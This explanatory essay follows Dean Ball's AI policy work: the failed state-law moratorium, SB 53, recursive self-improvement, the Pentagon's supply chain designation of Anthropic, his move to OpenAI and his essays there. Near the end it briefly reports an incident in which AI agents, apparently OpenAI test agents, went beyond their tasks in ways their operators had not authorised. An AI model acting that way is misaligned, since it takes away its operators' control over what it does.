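Under the most disputed provision, federal agencies distributing AI-related money would "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Reason Foundation favours free markets, but its *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* warned that this could let agencies reward or punish states at their discretion, citing $100 million in research grants that the National Science Foundation awards to universities as an example. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* called the provision "a soft moratorium on state AI laws".

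The plan's wording partly answers the criticism. It covers only AI-related funding over which agencies already have discretion, and it says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". The idea also makes sense in some cases. If a grant pays hospitals to try diagnostic software that their state forbids them to use, the money would do more good elsewhere. But the plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", which leaves the decision to the officials who control each grant. Ball's complaint about official discretion under SB 1047 applies here too. The plan's recommendations were not legally binding, though, so the harm would depend on what agencies did with them.

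Ball had earlier favoured overriding state laws directly. While SB 1047 was pending, he helped write a draft federal bill that would have voided state laws like it. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* presented the draft as a defence of open research and publishing. Under the plan, by contrast, a state could keep its rules but risk losing money.

While the newsletter was paused, in May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. A Senate version released on June 5 tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Republican Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then worked on a compromise. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that it would have lasted five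 years and exempted general laws that did not unduly burden AI.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. On July 4, Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium.

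Ball published no analysis of any of this in Hyperdimensional, though he had written about the danger of state overregulation almost since the newsletter began. He may have advised on the moratorium, or privately thought it a mistake, but we can only guess, because his White House essay deliberately leaves out internal disputes. The plan's funding provision may predate the votes on the moratorium, since most of the draft existed in late April, before the House had voted. So although the plan came out three weeks after the Senate vote, the provision may not have been written to replace the moratorium.

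He also published nothing in July when the administration again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. In September he told Statecraft that there was a reasonable case for selling China some chips, but that the government needed a rule for how many could be sold and how good they could be. He added that he could say this because he no longer worked for the White House.

### Why he left

Ball announced his resignation on August 11 in the Hyperdimensional post "Know Thyself". His main reason was that he doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan, though he had been confident he could write it. He also believed he could do more for AI policy from outside government, and his first child was due in a few months. He denied that he was leaving over a policy disagreement or that anyone had pushed him out.

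Statecraft's interviewer pressed Ball on whether he should have stayed. The plan, for instance, called for intelligence agencies to collect information on China's leading AI labs and share it with policymakers, and somebody who understood AI would have to make sure they did. Ball answered that his technical knowledge would not help much, because he had barely worked with those agencies and the task needed people they already trusted. This is a fair account of his strengths, but the person who knew the plan best still left 19 days after its release, when its success depended on agencies that had no obligation to follow it.

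By his account, Ball missed being able to publish a speculative idea, hear why it was wrong and change his mind the next week, which explains why he went back to the newsletter in particular. Publishing a White House draft that way might upset a trade negotiation or frighten companies. Before he started the job, he had written himself a letter about the risk of losing touch with the world outside the White House, and by the summer he felt it happening.

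Kratsios publicly thanked Ball for his "tremendous work", but a director would probably say that about most departing staff. Ball's later conduct is better evidence that he left on good terms. By June 2026 he was openly criticising the administration, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that year if he had still been in government. Since he was willing to say that, he had little reason to hide an earlier quarrel.

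## How have its positions and its independence changed since it resumed?

Ball immediately resumed weekly publication, with eight posts between August 11 and September 25, 2025, on subjects ranging from the electricity grid to what he considered the first landmark lawsuit about AI. He became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and his biography also lists positions at the Heritage Foundation, Yale Law School and Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI companies. He kept publishing weekly into early 2026, then slowed to two or three posts a month. Within a year of his return he had backed a California law on frontier AI, attacked the administration he had served, and gone to work for one of the labs he wrote about.

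### Why he backed SB 53

Scott Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Ball supported the new bill, citing, among other reasons, the new abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in the same month as the veto. Ball had argued in 2024 that policy should respond to known facts, so he could change his mind about the danger and still hold that principle.

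SB 53 also requires much less than SB 1047 did, because it relies on disclosure rather than liability. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what, if anything, they do about them, and then follow what they published. New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Both laws cover the risks of models that a lab uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

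Like Ball's 2024 proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, the law lets each lab decide what goes in its safety plan. In his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball called this a limitation but also a strength, because he thought engineers were more likely than officials to work out the best safeguards.

His other views on regulation changed less. A summary of his late 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, lists transparency rules and whistleblower protections among the few measures he would adopt early, since they help in almost any future. He would also act early on well-defined threats with known technical remedies, such as some in biosecurity. For most other rules he wanted more certainty, because he thought a person may bet privately on a forecast but should be slower to impose it on millions of people. He expected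 thresholds based on training compute to become outdated, and preferred rules that apply to companies with certain characteristics. Such rules would suit a world in which training keeps getting cheaper, but they could miss a small firm with a dangerous model, which was close to Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

Ball still wanted Washington to set most of the rules. His own preemption proposal combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a bar on some kinds of state AI law, whereas the moratorium that failed in the Senate had offered no national standard in return. His support for SB 53 was consistent with this, because a state disclosure law can serve as a model for a federal one. He also kept tracking state laws, publishing a check-in ten days after his return and a survey called "The AI Patchwork Emerges" on January 15, 2026. "Patchwork" is the standard term for what preemption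 is supposed to prevent. In early March, the newsletter's home page showed 36 likes for the survey and 159 for a February essay on AI research. The newsletter had become known for covering state bills, but its readers seem to have become more interested in the labs.

### Recursive self-improvement

The February essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, was the first of two on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ball wrote that America's frontier labs had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. Each lab had a workforce in the single-digit thousands. He expected the effective workforce to grow to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI agents that never sleep and only aim to make themselves smarter. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex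 and reported that its researchers had used the model to monitor and debug its own training.

A week later, in Part II, Ball gave a range of outcomes. At the low end, labs would release noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the high end, each advance would speed up the next and produce superintelligence between a few months and two years after automated research began in earnest. He thought both extremes were possible and something in between was most likely. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, broadly agreed but warned readers not to think the explosion had started. The group estimated that the systems of early 2026 sped up AI research by less than 50% overall, because they could still do only parts of the work.

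Ball described the law at that point much as a supporter of SB 1047 might have. He wrote that the United States had no safety or security standards for frontier models and no cybersecurity rules for the labs, and that nothing specifically limited what a lab could do with an AI built by other AIs. The country relied on "faith in the frontier labs". He still opposed imposing standards for the time being, because he doubted that officials could write any that improved on what the labs already did, and he thought a bad attempt would probably make security worse.

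He proposed instead to check whether the labs keep their word. He imagined a law that required Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditing, where nobody could tell whether the number was true. In reality, private auditors check a company's books against standards written by a private body, which a federal regulator oversees. Ball put the average cost of this auditing at under 0.1% of revenue. Disclosures under SB 53 have no comparable audit. Within 24 hours of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI safety group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI on X of breaking the law, and no trusted institution could settle the dispute.

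Under Ball's plan, private expert bodies would verify that labs meet their published safety and security claims, and would report to the public and the government. Federal agencies would oversee these bodies, because the questions are national. The plan might not need a new law, since insurers could refuse to cover labs that had not passed verification. Ball called it part of his work on private governance, but it is more modest than the proposal he finished just before entering government, which offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. He admitted that the industry might capture its verifiers, that the cost might keep new companies out, and that verification might become box-ticking.

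He did not resolve a problem with the plan's timing. He suspected that independent verification would be ready "over the coming year or two", but in his fastest scenario superintelligence could exist by then. Verifiers would also establish only that a lab had followed its own plan, which could be a poor one. Someone who took the fast scenario seriously might want at least a few binding rules first, even clumsy ones.

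Ball already had outside interests months before he joined a lab, and he disclosed them at the end of the post. He was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He also advised and held a small equity stake in Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would presumably gain if insurers took on the role he described. He declined to judge the accusation against OpenAI because he was advising an organisation that was drafting a report on how SB 53 was working.

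### "Clawed" and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Ball published *Clawed* (2026) on March 2, during a fight between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

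*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a court opinion that recounts the dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Defence procurement officials normally use this designation against suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

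In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN that week, Ball said that threatening Anthropic's existence over a contract dispute was "not how America should work". The formal order covered only defence work, which was not enough to put Anthropic out of business, but a contractor that has to remove Claude from its Pentagon projects may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere. Ball suggested that in an emergency the government could invoke the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power. In ordinary times, he wanted oversight modelled on banking regulation, which supervises institutions rather than individual products. He rejected state ownership of the labs, which he thought would make them less trusted abroad and end in tyranny.

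*The Anthropic-DOD skirmish is the first major public debate*, a Ben's Bites digest entry on "Clawed", summarizes Ball's view that institutions behaved "erratically, maliciously, and without clarity" in the first big public argument over who controls frontier AI.

The Pentagon said it needed Claude for every lawful purpose, and it also worried about what Anthropic might do to the software. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this. The Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The worry has some basis, because an AI developer, unlike a rifle maker, can change its product after the sale by retraining it. If the danger is real, it exists in contractors' systems too. But the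 worry is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the department was demanding wider use of Claude a week before it found Claude too risky to keep. The case depends mostly on whether the designation was a precaution or a punishment, and the courts have disagreed about that.

They could disagree because the Pentagon used two separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance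 to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

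"Clawed" is good evidence of Ball's independence when he wrote it. In it he attacked an administration where he had friends and former colleagues, and defended a company whose safety politics he had often opposed. Four months later he was working for that company's main competitor.

### Going inside OpenAI

Ball announced on June 18, 2026, that he would join OpenAI on July 6 as Head of Strategic Futures. His small team would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and work on catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, the labour market, and relations between the labs and the government. It would draft proposals for legislation and rules for the company itself.

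He explained the decision in Hyperdimensional. He had come to believe that the labs would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. From outside a lab, he wrote, that idea remained "hopelessly abstract", and he could not develop it further without seeing how labs make such decisions. This follows from the February essays, because if the law leaves safeguards to the labs, someone who cares about safeguards has a reason to work at one. He had been considering such a move for a few months when OpenAI approached him.

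On paper, his terms gave him wide editorial freedom. Nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit what he wrote in the newsletter, on X or in a book due from Penguin Press in 2027, and he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He wrote that he would have turned the job down otherwise. The exceptions were confidential plans, future products, and lawsuits about which he might have non-public information. Kwon told Axios that the two would not always agree, "which is a good thing".

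The exceptions are normal for any employee, but they cover the matters an insider knows most about. Ball also warned that he did not expect any disagreement with OpenAI to be stark, since he shared many of its aims, and that he would have to find the right tone for the new role, as he had in the White House. He stressed that the choice of tone would be his own. But a writer can soften a criticism without being asked, and no promise about prior approval can prevent that.

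An essay Ball wrote around the time of the move shows how hard it would be to detect a loss of independence. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted it on June 26 under the title "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do". Ball warned that a lab has only the few months before rivals catch up to recover the costs of a frontier model, so every week of delay to a release shortens that time. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". OpenAI would welcome this argument, but Ball had been arguing against government control of AI since his first post and might well have written the same essay with no job in prospect.

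### The quarrel over Chinese models

The first public test came within weeks, on X, as the Trump administration was deciding how to respond to increasingly capable Chinese models. Many of these models have open weights, so American companies can run them without paying an American lab. Ball said the administration would eventually settle on creating regulatory risk around the models' use as "their best strategy". Companies would then avoid the models out of caution, even if no law forbade them. He pointed out that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, and that regulated companies had taken this as a signal to avoid it too.

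David Sacks, his former White House colleague and by then an outside adviser on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules to its own advantage. OpenAI sells access to models that compete with Chinese models. Ball answered that he had not been recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and said the Pentagon's restrictions had come from a democratic process and were not a "Deep State scheme".

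Sacks's question was fairer than Michael's insult, and Ball's answer only partly resolves it. A prediction is not a recommendation, but when Ball called something the government's "best strategy", a reader who did not know him could easily have taken it as advice. His record does not settle the question, because he had long defended developers' freedom to publish their models' weights and had also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones. He could have taken either side without contradicting himself.

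The episode does suggest that he was free to cause trouble for his employer. Axios thought the spat might bring OpenAI closer scrutiny from the administration, and a cautious press office would be unlikely to have approved the original post. But the episode did not test whether he would oppose OpenAI on something it wanted, since weaker Chinese competition would help the company.

Others objected to the job itself. In August the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks people who move between government and industry, profiled him in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The profile lists his industry affiliations alongside his government work. Such ties are a good reason to check his arguments more carefully, but they cannot show that a particular argument is wrong. He already held most of the positions that suit OpenAI when a think tank paid him.

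### Essays on OpenAI's blog

Since August, Ball has had a second place to publish, a blog his team opened on OpenAI's website. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he wrote that the blog's central question is how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once very powerful AI arrives.

The essay argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has given ordinary people bargaining power. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres generate the revenue, a state may no longer need popular consent, and people could lose control even if they keep voting. Ball wanted power to check power, as James Madison did. He did not conclude that AI should be as decentralised as possible, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is no better balanced. He accepted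 collective action against a "small but serious category of risks", provided it stays narrow.

This is a change of emphasis from the newsletter's first post. In January 2024 Ball worried mainly that fear of AI would give the state too much control, and he described private firms mostly as capable and underrated. In this essay he wrote that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy, which is surprising to read on OpenAI's website and to his credit. He was more tactful about OpenAI elsewhere in the essay. He cited "the recent Hugging Face incident", in which AI agents went beyond their tasks in ways their operators had not authorised. This appears to be the July episode that The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) attributes to hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents. Ball did not say whose agents they were.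 Many of his readers would have known, but he would probably have named the company if he were still an outside critic.

In October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard that he adapted for Intelligence Age on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that people in the AI industry have largely accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments. They accept it, he argued, because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He urged his listeners to reject that future. The criticism is serious and applies to his own employer, although he directed it at the whole industry.

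Two years earlier, Ball would have published an essay like this on Hyperdimensional. On Intelligence Age, it carries a note that the views are the author's and not necessarily OpenAI's, but readers cannot tell from the note whether anyone at the company reviewed the text first. In June, Ball promised that nobody there would review what he wrote in his newsletter, on X or in his book before publication, but he did not mention a company blog.
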